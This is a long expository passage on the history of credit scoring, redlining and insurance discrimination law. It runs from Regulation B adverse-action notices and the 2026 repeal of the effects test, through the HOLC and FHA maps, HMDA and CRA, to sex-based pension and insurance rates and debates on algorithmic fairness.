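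The circulars now carry doubtful weight because in May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents and moved away from regulating by guidance. But the circulars only interpreted Regulation B. The official guide still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", with no exception for complicated models. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the 2026 changes to the regulation left the rules on notices and record keeping alone.

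### Gaps between groups and the effects test

A notice gives the reasons for one person's refusal, so it cannot show whether a scorecard refuses one group more often than another. The Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress compared racial and ethnic groups on one widely used credit score, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. A person at 50 ranked above half the population. The average was 54.0 for white people, 54.8 for Asian Americans, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for black people.

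Black borrowers fell behind somewhat more often than white borrowers with the same score, and the Federal Reserve could not fully explain the difference from credit records. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, partly because their short credit histories made them look like young borrowers. A score can therefore predict well overall and contain no forbidden factor, yet still be unfair to a particular group.

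Until 2026, Regulation B offered a remedy through the "effects test", its name for disparate impact. Suppose a lender can choose between two scorecards with the same losses. Both approve 60 percent of white applicants, but the first approves 40 percent of black applicants and the second approves 48 percent. A lender that insisted on the first scorecard could be liable under the effects test, because the second would have served its business equally well.

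In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) justifies the change mainly by the wording of the Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying heavily on a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which refers to results. The credit Act only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other grounds.

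Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which also has no wording about results. The CFPB answered that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. It found nothing similar in the credit Act. The age exception, for instance, permits lenders to treat people differently by age, which would otherwise be intentional discrimination.

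The legislative history favours opponents of the change. The Senate report of 1976 said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited the *Griggs* ruling on employment. Supporters of the change objected that the report came two years after Congress chose the Act's main wording, but this is a weak objection because Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) stressed that the proposal would overturn five decades of agency interpretation. The CFPB's stronger argument is that committee reports are not law, and that the Supreme Court has never found disparate-impact liability from such reports alone.

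The two sides also disagreed about the practical effects. The CFPB feared that lenders would consider race when designing their policies in order to avoid lawsuits, or would hold back new methods that might widen access to credit. Opponents objected that the CFPB had given no example of lenders considering race for this reason. They also argued that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. One anonymous supporter of the rule claimed there was no clear evidence that the test had improved access to credit for the groups it was meant to help. Nobody seems to have measured well whether the test widened or narrowed access, partly because data on race are lacking.

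The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It still forbids lenders to design or apply a neutral factor as a proxy with the intention of favouring or harming a protected group. A lender that chose the first scorecard above out of habit is now safe under Regulation B, but one shown to have chosen it to keep black applicants out is not.

Disparate-impact law still covers mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and several states have their own rules for car loans, cards and other credit. But federal agencies are withdrawing from enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Lenders are also challenging state rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the lenders' argument that the state's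 rule would push them into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in Washington in May 2026, and two other groups sued it in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The judges need not accept the CFPB's reading, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. The CFPB cited that ruling when it abandoned the Federal Reserve's interpretation.

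### Whether the reasons help

There is little evidence on whether refused applicants read their notices, understand them or do better afterwards. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that some analysts think the notices rarely give people anything they can act on. That criticism is plausible, since the official rules allow a notice to consist of four short phrases, with no amounts and no indication of which change would matter most.

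The evidence on corrections is indirect. Disputes usually succeeded in the Federal Trade Commission's 2013 study, but the participants had a trained helper, while a refused applicant has only the notice. If the notice gives "late payments" as a reason and the applicant has always paid on time, the applicant can see what the mistake is. Nobody knows how many people follow up such mistakes.

The duty seems to have had more influence on lenders. *Five policy uses* concludes that the requirement to explain refusals strongly shaped the algorithms that lenders used, even before the circular of 2022. Lenders that had to give true reasons for every refusal had a strong motive to keep their models simple enough to produce them, whether or not anyone read the notices. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the models that lenders would otherwise have adopted. It may also weaken as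 methods such as Shapley values make it easier to produce plausible reasons for any model.

Specific reasons were still a better remedy than only the name of a credit bureau, and they cost lenders little once scorecards were on computers. Their main weakness is that the lender chooses the comparison that determines which reasons are given, and the applicant sees only the result. An examiner could check that choice from the records lenders must keep, but would need the scorecard and the averages as well as the applicant's file.

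## Redlining and the lending disclosure laws, 1933–1977 and since

A notice of refusal covers a single case, so it does little to protect people against redlining, which the federal government practised from the 1930s into the 1960s. In 1968 Congress banned racial discrimination in home lending. In 1975 it required mortgage lenders to publish where they made loans, and in 1977 it told bank regulators to consider a bank's record in poorer areas when the bank applied to expand. The published figures changed lending mainly when people outside the banks analysed them and a regulator or prosecutor could act on the findings.

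### Four grades on a map

The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency founded in 1933, refinanced mortgages on easier terms for homeowners whom the Depression had left unable to pay. It made nearly a million loans before it stopped lending in June 1936. In 1935 it began to map the risk of lending in each neighbourhood of more than 200 cities, with help from thousands of local brokers and appraisers.

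Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, reprint HOLC's descriptions of its four neighbourhood grades. An A neighbourhood was "homogeneous" and in demand in good times and bad. A B neighbourhood was like a 1935 car, still good but not what people with money were buying in 1937. A C neighbourhood was becoming obsolete and faced "infiltration of a lower grade population". In a D neighbourhood, which the maps showed in red, these changes had already happened.

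Race could determine an area's grade. An HOLC file on part of Tacoma, Washington, noted that the area might have been graded a "low yellow", or weak C, without its black and "low class Foreign" families. In 1930, black people made up 14.6 percent of residents in areas later graded D (red) and 1.5 percent in those later graded C. According to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), the maps recorded segregation more than they created it, since black households already lived mostly in distressed areas of Northern cities. About half of the white residents of major cities also lived in red areas.

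### The grid at the Federal Housing Administration

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934, insured private lenders against default. In return, lenders had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments than usual. By 1940 the FHA insured 13 percent of the country's outstanding mortgage debt on one- to four-family homes.

Its staff scored each application on a set of grids. The 1938 edition of the Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* includes the one for builders and other commercial borrowers. An examiner marked each of four features from 1 to 5, and each mark earned a fifth of the feature's weight:

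points = weight × mark ÷ 5

| Feature | Weight | Example mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 15 | 4 | 12 |
| Motive for borrowing | 20 | 3 | 12 |
| Financial condition | 30 | 4 | 24 |
| Earning prospects | 35 | 4 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | | 76 |

The grid also had a "Reject" column. A single mark there required the examiner to recommend refusing the application, no matter how many points the other features had earned. On a parole table or credit scorecard, by contrast, a good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another.

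The Federal Housing Administration's 1936 *Underwriting Manual* also rated locations on a grid, in which "protection from adverse influences" carried a weight of 20. The FHA told its valuers not to hesitate to reject a location with little or no such protection. The adverse influences included billboards, stables, chicken coops, schools, churches, public playgrounds and "incompatible racial and social groups" living nearby. Valuers had to predict whether such groups would move in, on the theory that a neighbourhood stayed stable only if its houses "continue to be occupied by the same social and racial classes". The FHA recommended deed restrictions on racial occupancy, which it considered usually more effective than zoning, and it counted a hill, a wide parkway or a college campus as useful protection.

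The FHA therefore used the race of the neighbours to predict house prices, so a white applicant with a good income could lose points for buying near black families. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) accept later research showing that prices did fall when a neighbourhood's racial make-up changed in a climate of racial hostility. But they think the FHA probably made the falls worse. A house is worth less if its next buyer cannot get a cheap loan, so by refusing to insure loans, the FHA helped cause the losses it predicted.

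### Which agency did the damage

For decades historians blamed redlining mainly on the HOLC's maps, which survived in the National Archives. The FHA destroyed its ratings and the records of where it had insured loans after opponents challenged it in court in the 1960s. Fishback and colleagues instead searched county land records, which list every mortgage. They collected more than 16,000 loans from Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, placed each one on the HOLC map and matched borrowers to the census. The table gives the share of homeowners and of each agency's loans in areas that the HOLC graded D.

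| City | Homeowners | HOLC loans | FHA-insured loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.4% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Peoria | 29.8% | 19.4% | 2.2% |
| Greensboro | 18.6% | 17.1% | 1.2% |

The HOLC lent in the areas that it later coloured red. In Baltimore, black people were about 10 percent of its borrowers but 4 percent of homeowners. In Greensboro and Peoria, their share of borrowers was close to their share of homeowners. The FHA insured loans to one black borrower in Greensboro, none in Peoria and 25 in Baltimore. Fishback and colleagues found an unexplained red pencil line across an FHA map of Greensboro, with nearly every insured loan on one side.

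This pattern arose partly because Congress had told the FHA to revive building, and builders rarely put up new houses for black buyers. Morgan Park in Baltimore suggests that the manual mattered too. It was a prosperous black neighbourhood beside a black college, with covenants that kept white residents out and streets that did not connect to the white area next door. Eleven of its 26 black homeowners had FHA loans. The FHA evidently accepted black borrowers if they were well off and lived apart from white people, but almost no other black neighbourhood met its conditions.

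Aaronson and colleagues measured what happened to neighbourhoods after the maps were drawn. They compared the areas within a quarter of a mile on either side of HOLC boundaries in 149 cities. A simple comparison would mislead because the two sides were already diverging before 1935. They therefore laid a grid over each city, selected lines that the HOLC had not used as boundaries for comparison, and gave the most weight to those where the two sides had been diverging in the same way.

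By 1970 the black share of the population was 11.3 percentage points higher on the D side of a real boundary than on the C side. Across the comparison lines, the gap had vanished by 1960. The house-value gap at the D–C boundaries widened from about 16 percent in 1930 to 27 percent in 1980, then shrank to under 3 percent by 2010. The researchers also looked only at boundaries that seemed arbitrary, perhaps drawn just to close a shape on the map. The two sides of these boundaries had been alike until 1930, but by 1970 the gap in the black share was 9.1 points. Yellow (C) areas suffered too. Almost no black people lived on either side of the B–C boundaries, yet Aaronson and colleagues attribute about half of the later gaps there in home ownership and house values to the maps.

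It is unclear how the maps could have done this. Fishback and colleagues note that the HOLC had made 90 percent of its loans before it drew any maps, tried to keep them from private lenders, and gave the FHA only three or four copies at some point between 1937 and 1940. The FHA had insured more than 700 loans in Baltimore before the first known HOLC map of the city, and it kept insuring loans in the same places afterwards. Aaronson and colleagues concede that nobody may ever know who used the maps. They also accept that where FHA and HOLC boundaries followed the same street, their estimates combine the effects of both agencies. In Chicago, the one city where researchers have compared FHA and HOLC maps, the two agencies gave the same grade to areas with about 82 percent of the population.

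One result is harder to attribute to the FHA. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, while the FHA insured loans in cities of all sizes. Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above that line with 26 unmapped ones just below it. Between 1930 and 1980, home ownership rose from 48 to 55 percent in the mapped cities and from 46 to 58 percent in the unmapped ones. This is real evidence against the view that the maps had no effect, although it comes from 53 small cities. The case against the FHA is stronger because its loans are on record, and a Baltimore lender wrote in 1937 that local institutions used its decisions as a common yardstick.

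Savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgages, kept lending in many areas that the FHA avoided, adjusting the down payment and length of each loan to its risk.

### Insurers leave the cities

Home buyers also needed fire insurance, because lenders would not give a mortgage on an uninsured house. Wriggins describes in *The Color of Property and Auto Insurance* how insurers refused to cover any home in large areas where black people lived, without clear evidence that the risk was higher. One company's guide advised its underwriters, the staff who accept or refuse customers, to keep a map with "a red line around the questionable areas". Insurers themselves could not buy affordable reinsurance, which covers them against very large losses, for city property.

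After the riots of the mid-1960s, President Johnson appointed a panel under Governor Richard Hughes of New Jersey. It reported in January 1968 that insurance had been scarce in the inner cities before the riots, and that the riots had caused a fairly small part of the industry's catastrophic losses. Some insurers told the panel that cover would return once the cities had dealt with urban decay. The panel thought the lack of insurance also contributed to the decay, since an owner without insurance could not borrow to make repairs.

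That August, Congress passed the Urban Property Protection and Reinsurance Act, which offered insurers federal reinsurance against riot losses in states that set up pools known as FAIR plans (Fair Access to Insurance Requirements). An owner whom insurers had turned down could ask for an inspection, and the plan had to judge the building on its own condition, regardless of the neighbourhood. The state's insurers shared the pool's profits and losses in proportion to their ordinary business in the state, so a company could no longer avoid a neighbourhood's losses by leaving it. If a pool lost $1 million, a company with 12 percent of the state's premiums paid $120,000, even if it had never sold a policy in the inner city.

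The laws that banned race-based life insurance rates had imposed no such duty to serve, and companies had obeyed them by no longer seeking black customers. Wriggins concludes that the pools restored a working market at very little public cost, and the government ended its reinsurance in the 1980s because private insurers no longer needed it. She also finds that the pools' policies often cost more and covered less, and that some companies kept redlining openly for decades. It is hard to measure how much of this continues, because insurers do not have to publish whom they refuse.

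### From a ban to a demand for figures

President Johnson signed the Fair Housing Act on April 11, 1968, a week after the murder of Martin Luther King. It forbade lenders to refuse a home loan, or to offer worse terms, because of race, colour, religion or national origin. In 1976 a federal court in Ohio applied the act to redlining, in a case brought by a white couple who wanted to buy in a racially mixed part of Cincinnati.

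The Act had weak enforcement. The federal housing department could only try to persuade an offender to settle, and until 1988 a victim who sued could win at most $1,000 in punitive damages. Proving discrimination was an even bigger obstacle. A lender could always cite the state of the house or the applicant's income to justify a refusal, and an applicant had no way of knowing how the lender had treated others.

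In 1968 Congress reversed the FHA's policy by telling it to insure loans in older and declining areas. In several cities, dealers used the new policy to sell unsound houses to poor buyers, who soon lost them. Gale Cincotta, a mother of six, saw this happen in Austin, her Chicago neighbourhood, and concluded that an area declined when ordinary lenders left and only FHA loans remained. In 1972 she helped to found National People's Action, a network of neighbourhood groups whose members picketed savings and loan associations and threatened to withdraw their deposits. The lenders answered that they did not redline and that few people in those areas asked for loans. Without the lenders' records, the campaigners could not prove otherwise.

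They found an ally in Senator Proxmire, the sponsor of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, who became chairman of the Senate banking committee in 1975. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act became law at the end of that year. It covered banks, savings and loan associations and credit unions with more than $10 million in assets and an office in a metropolitan area. Each year these lenders had to publish the number and value of their home loans in each census tract, a district of a few thousand people, or in each ZIP code where tract figures were hard to produce. They also had to list FHA loans separately, the distinction Cincotta cared about. Congress added that it did not mean to encourage unsound loans or direct credit to particular places.

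The figures could show that a gap existed but not what caused it. Suppose a bank made 40 loans in a white tract and eight in a black tract with the same number of houses. It might have received 50 applications from the white tract and ten from the black tract, and approved 80 percent of each. The published totals would be the same if it had instead received 40 applications from the black tract and approved only a fifth of them.

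The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, also Proxmire's work, added a penalty. He argued that a bank charter was a public privilege, and that a bank taking deposits from a neighbourhood ought to lend there. The Act told bank examiners to assess how well each bank met the credit needs of its whole community, including low- and moderate-income areas, as far as safe banking allowed. Regulators then had to consider that record whenever the bank applied to open a branch or merge. PolicyRisk's *Bank Regulators Hit Undo on Their Community Reinvestment Rules* explains that members of the public can comment on a bank's record, and that regulators can deny an application or attach conditions if the record is poor. The Act set no quotas and gave nobody a right to sue.

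### Atlanta, 1988

The best-known use of the figures was "The Color of Money", a series by Bill Dedman published in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* in May 1988. Dedman compared $6.2 billion of home loans made between 1981 and 1986 with census data and found that banks and savings and loan associations made about five times as many loans per 1,000 homes in white neighbourhoods as in black neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

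The lenders objected that they could not lend to people who did not apply, and that the figures left out independent mortgage companies, which did much of the lending in black areas. Both objections were fair, and Dedman could not fully answer them from data that omitted applications. But the city's large banks announced new loan funds within weeks, and the Justice Department began investigating Atlanta lenders. In 1992 it settled with one of them, Decatur Federal, which paid $1 million to 48 black applicants. Investigators had used the published figures to decide where to look, but the government built its case on the lender's own loan files.

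Congress answered the lenders' objections in 1989 by extending the disclosure law to independent mortgage companies and making lenders report every application, with the outcome and the applicant's race, sex and income. It also required regulators to publish their reinvestment ratings, which until then only the banks had seen. In 1990, the first year with national figures on applications, lenders refused ordinary home-purchase loans to 33.9 percent of black applicants, 21.4 percent of Hispanic, 14.4 percent of white and 12.9 percent of Asian applicants.

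### The Boston study

The lenders now had a new reply, which was that the reports left out credit history, debts and the size of the down payment. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tested it. They asked 131 lenders in the Boston area for 38 further facts about each black or Hispanic applicant of 1990 and about a random sample of white applicants, which gave them roughly 3,000 usable cases. They then fitted an equation of this kind:

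chance of refusal = F(a + b₁ × debts + b₂ × credit history + … + r × minority)

F turns the sum into a probability, and r measures how much more likely lenders were to refuse a black or Hispanic applicant than a white applicant whose other answers were the same.

Lenders had refused 28 percent of the minority applicants and 10 percent of the white ones. The added facts explained more than half of that 18-point gap. The unexplained part was about six points in the first report, in 1992, and about eight in the version published in a leading economics journal in 1996. Most applicants of every race had some flaw in their record, so a loan officer could usually find a reason to refuse but could also overlook it. Munnell and colleagues suspected that officers overlooked flaws more readily for white applicants.

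Critics first attacked the data. The economists Theodore Day and Stan Liebowitz found impossible entries, such as implausible interest rates, and argued that the racial gap disappeared once they removed doubtful cases. Others cleaned the same data in different ways and still found the gap. In *The Color of Credit* (2002), Stephen Ross and John Yinger examined each objection and concluded that no reasonable correction for errors removed the gap, but they could not rule out that minority applicants had used lenders with different standards.

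Gary Becker, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed a different test. If lenders demanded more of black applicants, those they accepted should default less often than white borrowers, and the available evidence did not show this. But the test compares average default rates, while discrimination affects applicants near the cut-off. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with up to a 10 percent risk of default and black applicants with up to 6 percent. It accepts 900 white applicants with a 1 percent risk and 100 with a 9 percent risk, whose average default rate is 1.8 percent. It also accepts 500 black applicants with a 1 percent risk and 500 with a 5 percent risk, whose average is 3 percent. The black borrowers default more often even though the lender held them to a stricter standard.

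The study is therefore good evidence of unequal treatment in Boston in 1990, though less certain than its headlines suggested. Conditions have since changed. The economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used confidential federal records, which include credit scores and the results of automated underwriting, and found that measurable risk explained most of the gap in recent refusals. They attributed part of the remaining one or two percentage points to risks they could not observe. Researchers outside government can't repeat their work, because the public files omit applicants' credit scores.

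### Whether the examinations raised lending

Aaronson and colleagues found that most of the gaps along the old HOLC boundaries began to close after 1970, and suggest that the lending laws helped. They cannot separate the laws' effects from those of other changes in American cities. Later studies of the Community Reinvestment Act have cleaner comparisons because the Act has a sharp income threshold. A census tract counts as low- or moderate-income if its median family income is below 80 percent of the median for the surrounding area.

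Bhutta compared tracts just below the threshold with tracts just above it in 2011. He found a small rise in bank lending, mainly in large metropolitan areas, and no sign that banks had taken the business from lenders outside the Act. The best evidence that the examinations matter comes from Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, who studied a 2014 change in which the government separated Philadelphia from richer suburbs in its statistics. For example, if the area's median income fell from $80,000 to $55,000, a tract with a median of $50,000 would move from 63 percent of the area median to 91 percent and lose its status, though its residents were no richer. In tracts that lost their status, home-purchase lending by banks covered by the Act fell by more than 10 percent. Other lenders replaced about half of the lost loans, often with costlier FHA loans.

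A 2012 study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that banks made about 5 percent more loans in the six quarters around a Community Reinvestment Act examination, and that these loans defaulted about 15 percent more often. Carolina Reid and colleagues replied that the examination may not have been the cause, because lending also rose in wealthier areas, where it earned the bank no credit under the Act. Examiners also review several years of loans, so a bank has little to gain from a burst of lending at the end. The Federal Reserve estimated in 2008 that only 6 percent of the high-priced loans made before the financial crisis went from banks to poorer borrowers or neighborhoods in the areas their examinations covered.

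### The rules since 2023

Examiners still work under rules from 1995, which test a large bank on its lending, investments and services. Regulators adopted a replacement in October 2023, but a federal court blocked it in March 2024 after trade associations sued. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint proposal to rescind 2023 Community Reinvestment Act final rule* (2025) describes a plan to return formally to the 1995 rules. At the end of July 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in proposing to amend the 1995 rules. The third regulator, the Federal Reserve, did not take part.

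The proposal would mainly change which banks face which tests. According to Covington's *The 2026 OCC/FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026), the limit for a small bank, which faces only a lending test, would rise from $412 million in assets to $1 billion. The full tests would apply above $10 billion instead of starting at $1.649 billion. The agencies expect 376 large banks to move into the middle category and 798 middle-sized ones to become small. According to Sweet's *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend* (2026), only 86 banks, about 3 percent of the total, would still face the full tests. Banks would also get credit for fewer kinds of grant to community groups. Jesse Van Tol of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, whose members often receive such grants, expected significant drops in rural areas.

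The effect on mortgages is hard to predict. The studies above measured home lending, and every bank would still have some form of lending test, but it would cover only the bank's main kinds of loan. Losses in investments and services are more certain, because examiners would no longer assess these at banks newly classed as small. The two agencies argue that the proposal would reduce the burden on community banks and make examinations clearer. *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked in September for more time to comment on the document, which is over 400 pages long. Banks supervised by the Federal Reserve would stay under the 1995 rules. Covington notes that the last such split, in 2020, ended with a return to the 1995 rules after a change of president.

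### When publication changed lending

Regulators rarely used the power that Congress gave them in 1977. By 1988 they had rejected only eight of some 40,000 applications on reinvestment grounds, and Proxmire complained that about 97 percent of lenders got good marks. But a neighbourhood group that filed a well-documented objection could delay a merger for months, so a bank might prefer to settle. In 1984 Cincotta and a coalition of local groups negotiated a $120 million lending programme with First National Bank of Chicago, which was buying another bank. First National needed the regulator's approval and could not dispute the disclosure figures that the campaigners had. Two other Chicago banks followed, which brought the total to $173 million.

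A bank can promise loans it would have made anyway, so such pledges do not prove new lending. But Raphael Bostic and Breck Robinson found in 2003 that lending to the covered groups did rise when agreements took effect. The pressure was also uneven, because a bank with no plans to expand had little to fear from a bad rating, and a city without an organized coalition or an interested newspaper might have nobody to read the tables.

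Independent mortgage companies show how much depended on the sanction. The 1989 amendments required them to publish data on their loan applications, as banks do, but the 1977 Act does not cover them, and they now make most American home loans. A group that finds a gap in their figures can go to the press or to court, but it cannot use the Act to hold up a merger. Neither law covers home insurers. Wriggins wants insurers to publish data on applications and refusals, as mortgage lenders do, which would at least let outsiders see where they still avoid selling. The record in Chicago and Atlanta suggests that regulators would also need the power to withhold something from companies with bad figures.

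## Sex-based rates and the defence of accuracy, from 1978

When life insurers charged black customers more, critics could argue that race was a proxy for housing, work and medical care. The case against charging by sex was harder to make, because both sides accepted that women live longer than men on average, so a pension paid until death costs more to provide for the average woman. In 1978 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether accurate statistics excused an employer for treating men and women differently.

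### The Los Angeles pension plan

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women the same monthly pension if they had the same age, salary and length of service. It expected its 2,000 female employees to draw their pensions a few years longer than its 10,000 male employees, so it took 14.84 percent more from each woman's pay than from a comparable man's. Marie Manhart and other employees sued in 1973 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

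A single rate would have cost the men little. If a man paid $100 and a woman $114.84, the single contribution that raised the same money would have been

(10,000 × $100 + 2,000 × $114.84) ÷ 12,000 = $102.47

Each man would have paid 2.5 percent more and each woman 10.8 percent less.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 against the department. Justice Stevens accepted that women as a class live longer, but said Title VII protects individuals. Many women die sooner than the average man, and they had taken home less pay without getting any extra benefit in return. He compared charging women more to refusing a tall woman a job that requires height because women are shorter on average.

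The department argued that without the surcharge men would subsidize women. Stevens replied that all group insurance involves subsidies and that only habit made this one look unfair. In figures from around 1950, a married man of 20 could expect to live to 70.9 and a divorced one to 60.6, but the surcharge took account only of sex. The department also charged men and women the same for a death benefit, which was worth less to women because they lived longer on average.

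Chief Justice Burger, in dissent, thought this misunderstood insurance. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but nobody can know in advance when she will die, so the average for her sex is the best available estimate of her lifespan. He added that sex accounted for every cause of the difference in lifespan between men and women, including causes nobody had identified. An employer could have asked about smoking, which Stevens thought explained a significant part of the difference, but not about unknown causes.

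Burger's argument was good, but it applied equally to race. Stevens noted that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite one, and insurers had merged their race-based tables in 1961. Burger replied only that the exception he relied on in the Act applied to sex alone.

The Court refused to order refunds, fearing that large retroactive awards could ruin pension funds. It also left employers free to set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy whatever pension that money would cover on the open market.

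### Nathalie Norris's annuity

Arizona thought its plan fitted that alternative. State employees could postpone part of their wages, and the tax on them, by investing with a company the state chose. At retirement they could take a lump sum, fixed payments for a set period or an annuity for life. Nathalie Norris, an employee of the state's Department of Economic Security, began putting in $199.50 a month in 1975. Education Week (1983) reported that a woman in her position would receive $320 a month for life, compared with $354 for a man who invested the same amount. Leaving out interest, she would have to collect for 16 years and seven months to receive as much as he would in 15 years.

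In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Arizona's retirement plan for state employees broke the law by paying women smaller annuities than men. Norris's lawyer had told the justices, "We must treat individuals as individuals, not as group statistics." The state had argued that the two annuities were worth the same because women would probably collect payments for longer. Justice Marshall answered that this was true only if one used people's sex to predict how long they would live, which the law forbade. The state was also responsible for the insurers' rates because it had chosen the insurers and asked them to quote separate rates for men and women.

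Justice Powell's dissent contains the fullest statement of the accuracy defence. Like Burger, Powell thought insurers had to sort people into groups. He argued that sex is easy to verify and does not change, and that checking every other relevant trait would cost too much. He took discrimination to mean arbitrary treatment, and he did not consider a table arbitrary if it matched experience.

He also warned of the cost. The Department of Labor estimated that equal benefits would cost pension plans $85 million to $93 million a year if insurers could move everyone to an average rate, and $428 million to $676 million if they had to raise women's benefits to the men's level. The Court chose the cheaper course by applying its ruling only to benefits from future contributions, and Justice O'Connor explained that employers could use tables averaged over their whole workforce. American pension reserves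 were growing by almost $50 billion a year in the 1970s, according to the Court's figures in *Manhart*, so the lower estimate was about 0.2 percent of one year's growth.

Powell was right that some women could lose. After a lower court ruled against it, Arizona stopped offering life annuities to anyone. An employee who wanted one had to withdraw her savings, pay tax on the whole sum and buy on the open market, where the rates would almost certainly depend on sex. Marshall observed that the state had another choice, since the University of Minnesota had persuaded two insurers to sell annuities to its staff on equal terms.

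### Congress, Montana and the European court

Title VII covers employers, so an insurer selling directly to the public could still charge by sex. In 1983 Congress considered bills to ban sex-based rates in all insurance, but none passed. A ban would have raised many women's premiums for life and car insurance, where sex-based rates usually favour them, so the industry could warn women that they would pay more.

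Montana passed a ban the same year, and from October 1985 it covered every kind of insurance. Other states acted only on particular kinds. In *Gendered Market Devices*, the sociologist Krippner notes that California's 2019 rule on car insurance put it on a short list of states with such rules, including Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan. The first federal law on insurers' rating practices was the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which stopped health insurers from charging women more. Krippner argues that sex has lasted so long as a rating factor because insurers built it into their pricing tools, and that it is convenient partly because of those tools.

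The European Union adopted a general rule against sex-based premiums and benefits in 2004, but it let member states keep them where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. *ECJ finally paves the way for unisex premiums and benefits* reports that every member state used this exemption at least in part. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged Belgium's exemption.

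Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser in the case, opposed the exemption on principle. In her opinion, which Pinsent Masons quotes, she objected to using sex as a "substitute criterion for other distinguishing features", and gave smoking, similar habits and the sports people play as examples of features not limited to one sex.

The European Court of Justice decided *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) on narrower grounds. The judges reasoned that the 2004 law already treated men and women as being in comparable situations, so an exemption with no end date contradicted its purpose. They struck out the exemption from December 21, 2012. Their reasoning did not depend on whether the statistics were accurate. JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011) reports that Test-Achats called the ruling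 a victory for both sexes, while the insurers' federation insisted that its prices had a sound actuarial basis.

### Whether activists chose the wrong argument

Critics made two arguments. The first was that people should not pay more because of a trait they did not choose. This cannot be the whole objection, because nobody chooses their age either, and few people object to pricing life insurance by age. However, everyone who lives long enough passes through the rates for every age, while a person is usually rated as the same sex for life. The second argument was solidarity, that the lucky should help pay for the unlucky.

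*Supposedly ‘fair’ algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*, by Ito, summarizes research by the historian Caley Horan, who wrote *Insurance Era* (2021). When civil rights and feminist groups challenged insurers in the 1970s, the companies replied that their risk classes were statistically correct. Activists then disputed particular statistics and classes, and so accepted the industry's assumption that a correct price was a fair one. Horan thinks they lost because they had not asked whether insurance should work that way at all.

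*Manhart* gives this thesis some support, since the women won without disputing the figures. But they had a statute that forbade the practice, and women buying their own policies did not. Better arguments might not have made up for the missing law. Norris's lawyer also won by appealing to individual treatment, which is almost the opposite of solidarity. An insurer could meet that demand by dropping sex and measuring each customer's habits more closely, which would widen the gap between what the lucky and the unlucky pay.

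Ochigame (2020) argues more broadly in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* that people have used calculation to settle political disputes since at least the seventeenth century. When England and Scotland negotiated their union in 1706, the English agreed to pay £398,085 and ten shillings, a sum calculated with compound interest, to compensate Scotland for higher future taxes. Ochigame argues that insurers similarly defeated the federal bills by using actuarial fairness to turn a dispute about private insurance into a technical question. On this view, today's mathematical definitions of fair algorithms also leave out the question of whether an institution should be scoring people at all.

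The comparison with insurance is partly valid. In the 1970s insurers equated fairness with accuracy, while current researchers usually treat the two as separate goals that may conflict, as Ochigame acknowledges. After the dispute over COMPAS, researchers proved that a risk score cannot be equally fair to two groups in every sense. The proof made a political choice easier to see, but it could not settle whether a court should use the score.

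Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein defended algorithms in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who turns someone down can hide the real reason, or may not know it. With an algorithm, somebody has to choose the outcome to predict, the factors to consider and the data to learn from, and an investigator can examine each choice. The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant and run the program again. Kleinberg and his colleagues added that these checks work only if the law makes firms keep the necessary records and hand them over.

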